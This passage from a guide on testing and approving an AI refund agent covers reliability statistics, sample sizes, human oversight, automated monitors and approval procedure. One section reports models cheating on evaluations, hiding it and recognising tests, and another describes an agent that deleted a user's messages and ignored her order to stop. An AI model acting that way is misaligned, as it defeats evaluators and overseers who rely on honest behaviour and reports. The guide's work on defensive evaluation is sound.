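Offline tests are easy to repeat and can't hurt a customer, so a team can include hostile messages and strange orders. But they are also easy to get wrong. If the retailer tests the agent on last month's requests using today's order records, many of those records will already be marked "refunded", and the agent can read the answer instead of working it out. The tester has to restore each record to the state it was in before the clerk made a decision.

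Shadow running avoids this problem because nobody has decided the request yet. But the clerks must decide without seeing the agent's proposal, because they would otherwise tend to agree with it. The retailer's existing approval log is therefore a poor substitute. It records how often clerks accepted the agent's proposals, which depends partly on how many mistakes they noticed.

The clerks, whose answers serve as the standard, also make mistakes. Suppose they are wrong once in 100 requests and the agent once in 1,000. In 3,000 requests, they will disagree about 33 times, and the agent will be wrong in only about three of those cases. A senior clerk should decide every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. Someone should also recheck a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the clerks may misread the policy in the same way. If 300 rechecked agreements contained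 no errors, the retailer could conclude only that such shared mistakes affect fewer than about 1 in 100 agreements.

Shadow running also provides no evidence of what would happen after the agent first departs from what the clerk did. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of a broken kettle but the clerk simply paid, nobody learns how the agent would have judged the photograph. Reviewers also can't learn how customers would respond to the agent's refusals, or whether they would soon discover which excuses get it to pay.

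To learn that, the retailer has to let the agent pay some refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest restricting what an agent can do in early phases, for example through limited interfaces or isolated environments. The refund agent might start with 50 randomly chosen requests a day, which caps its payments at $2,500 a day. This already gives the agent authority to make payments, so the reviewers should first approve it as a narrow scope with an end date, after the logging and stop tests have succeeded. The team needs this approval even if it calls the trial a "pilot".

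Complaints are a misleading measure of success during this phase. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but few report receiving money they weren't owed. Clerks therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the live refunds.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may decide the same request differently on different occasions. Suppose it refuses a forbidden refund 90% of the time, and each decision is independent of the others. If a customer sends the request eight times, the chance that the agent refuses all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the customer is more likely than not to get the refund. The same calculation applies to a job with eight steps that each succeed 90% of the time.

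Researchers measure an agent's reliability with pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. To estimate it, testers usually run each task n times and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n runs, then average the result over all tasks. *WRIT* (2026) credits this method to Yao and colleagues. For example, if an agent decides a request correctly in six of eight runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the successes and 70 ways to choose any four runs, so its pass^4 on that request is 15/70, or 21%.

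Scores often drop sharply when agents must succeed repeatedly. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in repeated runs passed every time, so a single run can't distinguish tasks that pass consistently from those that pass only sometimes.

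Ranking agents by one-run scores can mislead a buyer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated pass^20 was only 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for single-run success (58%) but second for pass^20 (47%).

Astra's result also shows that real attempts are far from independent. If it had the same 58% chance on every run of every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about once in 50,000 tries. It did far better because it could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Agents can also fail just as consistently. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis in several stages, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

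*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never. If the refund agent never decides a certain kind of request correctly, one test run is usually enough to find the problem, and the retailer can send those requests to a clerk. Requests that the agent decides inconsistently are harder to find, because it may happen to get them right in a single test. The tester should run a few hundred requests eight times each and list every one on which the agent's decisions differed.

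An inconsistent agent may give different answers to two customers with identical claims. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this will erode trust. It also recommends checking whether an agent takes a similar path each time. If an agent only sometimes reads the refund history before paying a claim, it may still give the same answer on most days, but an auditor will find it harder to establish whether it followed the policy.

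### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose the retailer can tolerate one wrongly paid refund in 1,000 requests. How many requests must the agent decide without a mistake before the reviewers can believe it meets that limit?

Call the agent's true error rate p. The chance that it gets one random request right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent requests right is (1 − p)^n. The reviewers want n to be so large that an agent right at the limit would rarely have a clean record. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time, so they solve

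(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So n is about 3/p. Conversely, if the agent makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 clean cases. (The same calculation gave the log auditor a sample of 299 for a limit of 1 in 100.)

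Even if the team's 200 requests were a fair sample, deciding all of them correctly would only put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.5%, or 15 wrong decisions a day.

An agent with an error rate above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, but this doesn't mean that an agent which passed has a 95% chance of being within the limit. If most agents that teams submit are above the limit, a fair number of those that pass will be too.

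A test that allows no errors also fails good agents that make a single mistake. Allowing one or two errors is fairer to them but requires a longer test.

| Errors allowed | Independent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

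An agent that is twice as good as the limit will probably fail all three versions. To pass reliably, a team needs an agent about ten times as good, or a much longer test.

The reviewers have to choose a row before the test begins. If a team finds one error in its first 2,995 cases and then extends the test to 4,740, an agent whose error rate is right at the limit has almost an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Unlimited retries raise the chance further. If the same agent takes the 2,995-case test ten times, with new requests each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The evidence file should therefore record every attempt and what the team changed between attempts.

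All these figures assume independent cases, but refund requests come in groups. A courier loses a van full of parcels, or a batch of kettles has a faulty switch, and dozens of customers write about the same problem. If the agent handles one of these requests correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the twentieth adds less evidence than the first.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the retailer needs about 8,690 clean cases instead of 2,995. If the requests in each group were nearly identical, the correlation would be 1, and 2,995 requests would count as only 150 independent ones.

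The correlation is hard to know in advance, and a test without errors cannot be used to estimate it. The tester can estimate it from the errors of an earlier version or make a cautious guess. Published results suggest that it can be large when the group consists of repeated runs of one task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for this grouping in its margins of error, and its margin for GPT-5.2 is about three times as wide as 10,140 independent runs would give. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, so the 10,140 runs contained roughly as much information as 960 independent ones. Running the same 150 refund requests 20 times each would measure the agent's consistency well, but it would be a poor substitute for 2,995 independent runs.

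It is better to draw requests from many days, products and couriers, and to limit the number from any one event. Two clerks who each spend a minute on a request would need 50 hours apiece to mark 2,995 requests offline. Shadow running can take less extra work because clerks have to decide the day's requests anyway. If they decided 300 a day without seeing the agent's proposals, the retailer would have 8,690 cases after 29 days. Limited live use is too slow for this purpose, since even 2,995 cases would take two months at 50 refunds a day.

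### Deriving the limit from the harm

The retailer should base the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the damage it is prepared to accept. At 1,000 requests a day, this limit allows an average of one wrong payment a day. The payment service enforces a cap of $50 per refund, so the average loss is at most about $50 a day, or $18,250 a year. The head of finance can compare that with the cost of having clerks check every request. If the service didn't enforce the cap, the same error rate could cost far more, and this estimate would not be valid.

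A customer can ask a clerk to review a wrong refusal by the agent, so the head of customer service might accept five a day, or 1 in 200 cases. To rule out a higher rate, the agent must handle about 600 independent cases without a wrong refusal.

A limit of one error in 1,000 requests would be far too loose for an agent that deletes customer records. At 1,000 requests a day, it would allow one wrongful deletion every day. If management could accept only one in ten years, the limit would be one in 3.65 million requests. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 11 million cases without an error, or 30 years of requests, to show that the agent met it. At any request volume, showing that an error happens at most once in a given period takes about three such periods without an error.

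No company will run that test, and a team that presents 3,000 perfect deletions has completed only a small part of it. The company has to limit the harm another way, such as by keeping deleted records recoverable for 90 days or leaving deletion to a person. Similarly, the payment service should block the refund agent from paying a stranger's account, because no practical test could show that the agent will never try.

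An error rate also means little without its denominator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily requests break the refund policy. An agent that paid every request would have a wrong-payment rate of only 5%. To meet the limit of one wrong payment a day, the agent must refuse at least 49 of those 50 requests.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of customers write in Polish and the agent wrongly refuses one in five of them, that adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate of wrong refusals, which is below the limit of 1 in 200. The retailer should therefore set a separate limit for any group it has particular reason to worry about. Each limit needs its own sample, so the list should be short.

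### When the evidence expires

Under the criteria for the refund agent, a test result already expires when the agent or the refund policy changes. How much the team has to retest depends on what changed.

| Change | How the refund agent might get worse | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It gives in more easily to customers who insist | Everything, including repeated runs |
| New prompt | A line asking for shorter replies leads it to skip a question about the item's condition | The difficult cases, and a comparison with the old version |
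| New tool | It can now read couriers' notes, which may contain instructions written by a stranger | Hostile messages, permissions and a random set |
| New user group | Business customers put ten items in one request | A new random sample from that group |

A change of user group is the easiest change to miss because the agent itself stays the same. If fraudsters discover the shop and the share of forbidden requests rises from 5% to 10%, an agent that recognises them just as well as before will make twice as many wrong payments. The retailer needs to monitor the mix of requests and treat the old evaluation result as no longer valid after a large shift.

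A supplier may also change a model without renaming it. The team can check for this by running a fixed set of requests every day and investigating any change in the answers.

Repeating a test of 2,995 cases after every edited sentence would be expensive, and teams might stop improving the agent to avoid it. For small changes, a cheaper option is to run the old and new versions on the same requests and have clerks examine only the cases where the results differ. Clerks can judge 12 differences in a few minutes. Some differences will be due to chance, so the team should run each version several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a paired test of this kind, which can detect that an agent now succeeds in two runs instead of one, even if it still sometimes fails.

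Repeated runs can vary more than one would expect. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes two rounds of testing with the same model and configuration. Results varied between runs on 25% of tasks in one round and 46% in the other. The second round used a subset of the first round's tasks, but chance in choosing them would not normally produce such a large difference. A team that compared only one round before a change with one round after it could easily mistake this variation for an improvement caused by the change.

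Test requests become less informative with reuse. Each time the team corrects the agent after seeing which requests it got wrong, the agent becomes better suited to those requests. After several rounds, a perfect score may show only that the team has fixed the failures it saw. The analyst should keep the final random set secret and replace it after each use.

Evidence of reliability can also become outdated when an agent gains authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy, and varying the timing of the tests and the presence of other agents. A refund agent may behave well when a clerk can answer its questions but guess when no clerk is available.

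### Agents that recognise tests or cheat on them

The calculations so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Findings from 2025 and 2026 give reviewers reason to doubt this.

METR reported in 2025 that recent models from several developers had achieved high scores by exploiting flaws in METR's tasks or scoring instead of solving the problem. When asked afterwards, the models often acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted. In one experiment, telling a model not to cheat made almost no difference.

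METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but considered none of its estimates robust because of the model's cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and counting the cheating as success instead of failure raised the estimate more than twentyfold.

AISI found that every model it checked in its cyber security tests sometimes attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, which suggests that training matters as well as ability.

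An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. AISI has warned that such an agent may no longer act as it would in normal use, and that removing detail from a test environment may not help, since an empty environment is itself suspicious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI respectively, report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that test recognition has already affected results.

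These findings come mostly from difficult programming and security tasks, many of them graded by software that a clever model can fool. A refund agent whose answers go to two clerks has fewer opportunities to cheat. Its cheating rate might be close to zero, and nobody should assume it matches the rates in those studies.

But when the limit is very low, even occasional cheating in tests can hide an error rate above it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Depending on the test and the type of cheating, at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the test records contained successful solutions that relied on cheating. If the refund agent got 0.2% of its test requests right only because it found the answers in the order records, it might get two in every 1,000 wrong in live use, which is twice the limit.

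Reviewers should give less weight to a good score if the agent could have accessed the answers or the scoring system, and no weight to the agent's own assurance that it followed the rules. Good behaviour also counts for less in an obviously artificial test, such as one with customers called "Test User" and orders for one cent. Shadow running is more convincing because the requests are real, provided the agent gets the same replies from the payment service as it would in live use.

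A bad test result usually deserves more trust than a good one, because an agent has little to gain by paying refunds wrongly in a test. The exception is a test of whether an agent can get around a control, because an agent that recognised the test might deliberately fail. This is another reason to test the refund agent's permissions by sending forbidden requests directly with its credentials.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to read the records of test runs, using software to help search them, and to close the loopholes they find. For the refund test, the analyst should read successful runs as well as failed ones, since a successful cheat looks like a correct answer. But finding no cheating in thirty runs would only show that the agent cheats in fewer than about 10% of cases, so the analyst's time is much better spent removing the answers from the order records before the test.

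## Conditions on human oversight

Even a refund agent that tests well will make some mistakes, and somebody has to find them after launch. Many approval forms address this with the phrase "a human is in the loop", which would also describe a clerk who approves a refund every two seconds. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams that have to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. The chart shows who is responsible, but reviewers also need to know whether that person would notice a bad refund and could stop the next one.

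### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and a working control. All five are necessary. For example, even an expert with every record on her screen can't judge a refund in two seconds.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act makes most of this a legal duty, although the EU has postponed the start date. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and specifies what providers' systems must enable people to do. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires companies that use these systems to choose suitable people to oversee them and to support those people.

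| Requirement | For the refund agent | How it goes missing | In the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The clerk sees the message, the order and earlier refunds | She sees only the agent's summary | Article 14: monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
| Time | About three minutes a case | A productivity target allows 30 seconds | Not named; Article 26 requires "necessary support" |
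| Competence | She knows the refund policy and the agent's usual mistakes | She has only ever worked from the agent's proposals | Article 14: understand the system's limits; Article 26: competence and training |
| Authority to refuse | She can reject a refund without asking the agent's team | Her manager questions every rejection | Article 14: disregard, override or reverse the output; Article 26: authority |
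| A control that works | Her switch blocks payments | The switch only sends the agent a message | Article 14: a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely |

The list is useful even for the refund agent, which these rules probably don't cover, but it is less useful as a test. Article 14 gives a number only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but a clerk who is aware of this tendency can still approve a bad refund.

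Each requirement can fail in ordinary ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The refund agent's request would have the same problem if it showed an order number and an amount but not that the customer had already received a refund.

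Small differences in effort also affect how well people oversee an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the retailer should expect too many approvals.

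Competence seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the general public followed incorrect advice from an AI system, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy West Point. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the gap doesn't show how much a course would help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising automated work erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and they recommend that people regularly do the work unaided. The retailer's clerks could decide a few dozen requests a week without seeing the agent's answer, which would also give the team fresh cases for its evaluation.

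Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have no stake in approving the output. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of refunds processed has such a stake, even if her job description allows her to refuse any of them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She seems to have had the other four items in the table and lacked only the control.

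### How well people supervise agents

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which describes a test of people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code. In a practice environment, 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

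The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have already approved so many requests.

Anthropic was arguing for fewer approval requests in its own product, and the testers were not risking their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A clerk who has to answer for the retailer's money might do much better than 13.6%, but the retailer would have to test its clerks to find out.

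Approval rates from real use are weaker evidence. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual requests, which could mean that they click without reading or that nearly all the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single request does, including matters of taste.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant in a simulation of everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Much of this was a harmless offer to call the airport, which 30 of 34 people accepted. Excluding that offer, they still approved 32%, including reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

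In a second group, a model screened the actions and sent participants only those it classified as needing a human decision. It sent all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. In a third group, people wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and 60% of the unrequested actions went through. All three groups reported a high sense of control. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, although the results were similar without them.

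In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily spotted faults that produced a visible failure, but often missed silent faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. A wrongly paid refund is a silent fault because the payment succeeds, the customer is happy, and the clerk's screen shows no error.

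Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. A clerk who reads the agent's reasons first may likewise check them carefully without looking at the refund history.

### Three designs for oversight

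*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people who use agents at work set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens or review the result afterwards, depending on risk, trust and time pressure. Organisations have a similar choice, and the right option depends mainly on the agent's autonomy stage.

| Design | Where it fits | How it fails | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Act with approval | People approve by habit, especially late in a long session | The share of planted errors they catch, including late in a shift |
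| Escalation of set cases | Act autonomously, for doubtful or costly cases | A bad case meets none of the conditions, or a person approves whatever arrives | Whether each kind of case reaches a person, and what that person does with it |
| Audit after the fact | Act autonomously, for small losses that the organisation can bear | The damage has already happened, and a small sample finds it late | The share of errors auditors catch, and the time to the first discovery |

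At the "advise" stage, people already review every output before they act on it, so the weaknesses of the first design apply there too.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a useful order of rules for escalation. The system first blocks what is never allowed, then lets through what is known to be low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. They sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether it can be undone. The refund agent's payment service could block any refund above $50 or to a new account, pay the ordinary cases in the written policy, and send the rest to a clerk. A request that nobody foresaw would then reach a clerk, whereas the agent would handle it alone if the team had instead listed the cases to escalate.

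*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that escalating as much as possible can make an agent less safe, because each escalation uses up some of a person's attention and the next one gets a less careful look. The safest escalation rate would then be below 100%. It depends on the people and the work, so a rate from someone else's system is a poor guide.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 1,000 refunds a day, that difference would be 96 cases, or nearly five hours of a clerk's time. Reviewers should therefore ask how many cases an agent will send to people, as well as how often it is right.

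The team also has to decide what happens when no clerk answers. If an escalated refund goes ahead after an hour without a reply, refunds will be paid without review on a busy afternoon, even though nobody decided to drop the oversight. The safer default is to leave the refund unpaid and tell the customer it will take longer.

Audits suit the refund agent because a single mistake costs at most $50, but they would not suit an agent that can send a month's payroll.

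### Planting errors

Planting known errors among real cases tests whether people catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries". If the retailer hides 50 refunds it knows to be wrong among real ones and clerks catch 45, their catch rate is 90%. Because 50 cases is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the retailer could not yet claim to meet a required rate of at least 85%.

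The planted refunds should resemble mistakes the agent has made in testing. If the tester invents obvious ones, such as a refund for a product the shop doesn't sell, the clerks will do well and the retailer will learn little. The planted refunds should also be rare, because clerks who find an error every few minutes may look harder than they otherwise would.

The five misses deserve as much attention as the rate. If all five were second claims on the same order, the clerks may be unable to see earlier refunds on their screen, which more training won't fix. If they all came in the last hour of a shift, the retailer needs shorter shifts.

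The tester also has to count correct refunds that the clerks marked as wrong.

On each of 50 working days, an internal auditor adds one wrong refund to the refunds that clerks audit. Each wrong refund is based on a mistake the agent made in testing. The clerks know about the practice but not which days or cases it involves. The criterion is not met if they miss more than five of the 50 wrong refunds, or if they reject a larger share of correct refunds than the head of customer service agreed beforehand. The evidence is the auditor's sealed list and the clerks' decisions. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the clerks' screen, workload or staffing changes.

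The auditor should add two planted cases on some days and none on others. The retailer can run this test before the gate, on refunds that other clerks have already approved. The planted cases then cost no money because they exist only in the audit queue.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for overseers who stop asking for more information. They warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people will learn to game them. For example, a clerk whose pay depends on her average review time can leave a case open without working on it. It is better to use the results to arrange breaks, rotation and training than to rank clerks.

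### How much to audit

Clerks can catch only the errors in their sample. Suppose the agent's rate of wrong payments rises to 1%, or ten a day, and the retailer audits a random 2% of refunds. The clerks look at 20 refunds a day, which contain on average 0.2 errors, and they catch 90% of those. They therefore find 0.18 errors a day. The average wait for the first discovery is

1 / (10 × 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 5.6 days,

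by which time the agent has made some 56 wrong payments, worth up to $2,800. That is only the average. In about one case in twenty, the first discovery takes more than 16 days.

The catch rate matters as much as the size of the sample. At 78%, the bottom of the interval, the average wait is 6.4 days. If the clerks did no better than Anthropic's testers, the wait would be 37 days, and the agent would have made nearly 370 wrong payments by then.

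To find an error within one day on average, the retailer has to audit 1 / (10 × 0.9) ≈ 11% of refunds. That is about 110 refunds a day, which take about 5.5 hours at three minutes each. Even then, the clerks will find nothing on the first day about a third of the time. Given how fast attention declined in Anthropic's test, three clerks should probably do about two hours each instead of one clerk doing it all.

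One planted refund a day is also a realistic frequency, since the 110 refunds audited would contain about one real error at a 1% error rate.

The retailer has to decide in advance how to respond when the audit finds a wrong payment. An agent at its limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 requests still makes one a day, and this audit would find one about every ten days, so stopping the agent each time would be an overreaction. If the rule were to stop it after three discoveries within a week, an agent at the limit would be stopped in only about 3% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 1%, the third discovery would come after about three days on average. A single discovery should still lead someone to search the log for similar refunds, because finding ten more of the same kind would be a better reason to stop the agent than any weekly total.

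### When software can take over some of the checking

An automated monitor checks an agent's actions and blocks the suspicious ones or passes them to a person. It can check all 1,000 refunds, and in Anthropic's test its performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers caught only six that it had allowed.

A monitor makes two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, and reducing one usually increases the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for an earlier version of the auto mode monitor. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A second, slower stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%.

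These rates come from a coding agent, but they illustrate the trade-off the retailer faces. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, a monitor with the first filter's rates would send clerks about 85 correct refunds a day and roughly one wrong one. After a few weeks, clerks would have good reason to dismiss its alarms unread, and approval fatigue would return. With the second set of rates, clerks would get about five alarms a day, but the monitor would miss one wrong refund in six.

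The 17% miss rate is also based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic measured false alarms on far more data, 10,000 ordinary actions. Most teams will have this imbalance, because a working agent takes far more correct actions than wrong ones. Reviewers should therefore ask how many wrong actions any claim about missed cases is based on.

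Having a person review only the cases a monitor is uncertain about does not catch all of its errors. Yan tested a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly stopped tools to 7%. The classifier had sorted the remaining missed tools with high confidence.

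Anthropic's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. For refunds, the customer's message may be manipulative, so the monitor should rely mainly on order and payment records. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also misread the policy in the same way.

A monitor that replaces human checking is an infrastructure prerequisite and needs a criterion of its own.

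> An engineer from outside the team tests the monitor on 300 wrong refunds it has not seen, covering every kind of mistake the agent made in testing, and 3,000 refunds that clerks have confirmed as correct. Before the test, the heads of finance and customer service sign limits on the share of wrong refunds the monitor may miss, overall and for each kind of mistake, and on the number of false alarms a day. The monitor fails if it exceeds any limit, or if the payment service pays the agent's refunds while the monitor is switched off. The evidence is the engineer's list of refunds and the monitor's record of every decision. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the monitor, the agent or the refund policy changes.

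The cases have to be unseen for the same reason as in the agent's own evaluation. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check, waited while Anthropic strengthened it, and then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An upgraded monitor can therefore be better overall and still miss some attacks it used to catch.

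A monitor that passes could justify a smaller random audit. If it caught 83% of wrong payments and the error rate rose to 1%, its daily alarms would increase from about five to about twelve, and someone would probably notice within a day or two. The retailer might then cut the random audit from 11% to 2%. But for mistakes the monitor can't detect, the average wait before detection would go back to 5.6 days and 56 wrong payments. The head of finance can accept that possible loss of $2,800 or keep the larger audit. Dropping the random audit entirely would be a mistake, because clerks who see only the refunds the monitor flags won't learn what it misses.

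Anthropic's check returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The refund agent could similarly go back to needing human approval for each payment if the monitor blocks several in a row.

### Whether oversight cancels the benefit

A manager might object that the retailer wanted to stop checking refunds but now has auditors, planted errors and a monitor that needs its own tests. The manager might also ask why the agent should pay refunds at all if people still spend hours on them every day.

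At three minutes each, clerks need 50 hours a day to approve all 1,000 refunds. The 11% audit takes 5.5 hours. If clerks also review 50 doubtful requests a day, the total rises to eight hours. The retailer still saves 42 hours a day, not counting the cost of running the tests and keeping someone on duty who can stop the agent. Most customers also get their money without waiting for a clerk.

The comparison slightly understates the value of approval, which can stop a wrong payment, while an audit only finds it afterwards. But with an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, approving every refund would prevent at most nine wrong payments a day, worth $450. The extra 44.5 hours over the audit would save about $10 an hour, which is less than a clerk costs in many countries. And a clerk who has to approve hundreds of refunds a day may not catch 90% of the errors. If clerks actually spend 36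 seconds on each refund, approval takes ten hours rather than 50, so autonomy would save much less, but the retailer would also give up much less protection.

The result depends on volume and on the cost of a mistake. At the same error rate, an agent that handled 20 refunds a day would make one error every five days. Even if a clerk audited every refund, it would take 5.6 days on average to find the first error, and the audits would take an hour a day. The clerk could instead spend that hour approving refunds before the agent pays them, so the retailer would have no reason to let the agent pay them without approval.

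## Holding the review: decision, exceptions and withdrawal

The retailer now has test results for the mechanisms that would take over the clerk's work, and someone has to make a decision based on those results. Most of the review takes place before the gatekeepers meet. By then, they should have signed the criteria, the team should have submitted its evidence, and someone outside the team should have checked it.

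### The order of the review

The gatekeepers sign and date the criteria before anyone runs a test. If a criterion turns out to be unworkable, they can correct it, but they then need a new test, because otherwise they would be setting the pass mark after seeing the score.

The team collects its results in an evidence file with one entry per criterion. Each entry contains the result, the raw records behind it, the tester's name, the agent version and every earlier attempt. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* (2026), a set of templates for financial firms, includes a form that links criteria to their evidence and permanently records the approvers' names, decisions and comments. The form marks each criterion only as met or not met. A retailer that copied it should add a third option, "not yet demonstrated", and treat that as unmet.

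Software can reject an incomplete file before anyone reads it. AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, recommends running automated checks first so that reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail them. For the refund agent, a script could confirm that every criterion has an entry, that all entries name the same agent version, and that no result has expired.

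An internal auditor who ran none of the tests then spends a few days looking for faults in the file. She checks that the tests took place after the gatekeepers signed the criteria, compares the tested agent's settings with those of the agent the team wants to launch, and recounts the totals from the raw records. She also repeats a few tests. If she repeats ten log reconstructions and gets the same result each time, up to a quarter of the originals could still be wrong, so her check can expose careless or invented results but not small errors.

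Before the meeting, each gatekeeper reads the file and writes down a verdict on every criterion, which makes it harder for the most senior person to sway the others by speaking first. At the meeting, the gatekeepers go through the criteria one at a time. The team answers questions but doesn't give a demonstration, because a demonstration adds little evidence beyond the tests but might still influence the gatekeepers.

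The decision record should make sense to someone who wasn't at the review. It should state the scope of approval, the result for each criterion, any exceptions and dissent, the approval's expiry date, and the events that would end it sooner.

### Who decides and who certifies

Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, two people must sign before an agent goes live: the deployment owner, who answers for what the agent does, and an accountable risk owner. Under the playbook, organisations should also agree in advance on what happens when the people responsible for operations and for risk disagree. For the refund agent, the head of customer service could be the deployment owner and the head of finance the risk owner, with the chief operating officer settling disputes.

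The head of customer service is also the sponsor, who asked for the project and promised the savings. She should have a say in the decision because she will have to run the service afterwards. But neither she nor the team that built the agent should certify the evidence, which means confirming that the file reports the results correctly. The engineers know what they designed the log to contain, so they will tend to read an ambiguous entry the way they intended it. The sponsor may already have told colleagues when the clerks will be free for other work. So even if both are honest, they may settle doubtful cases in the agent's favour.

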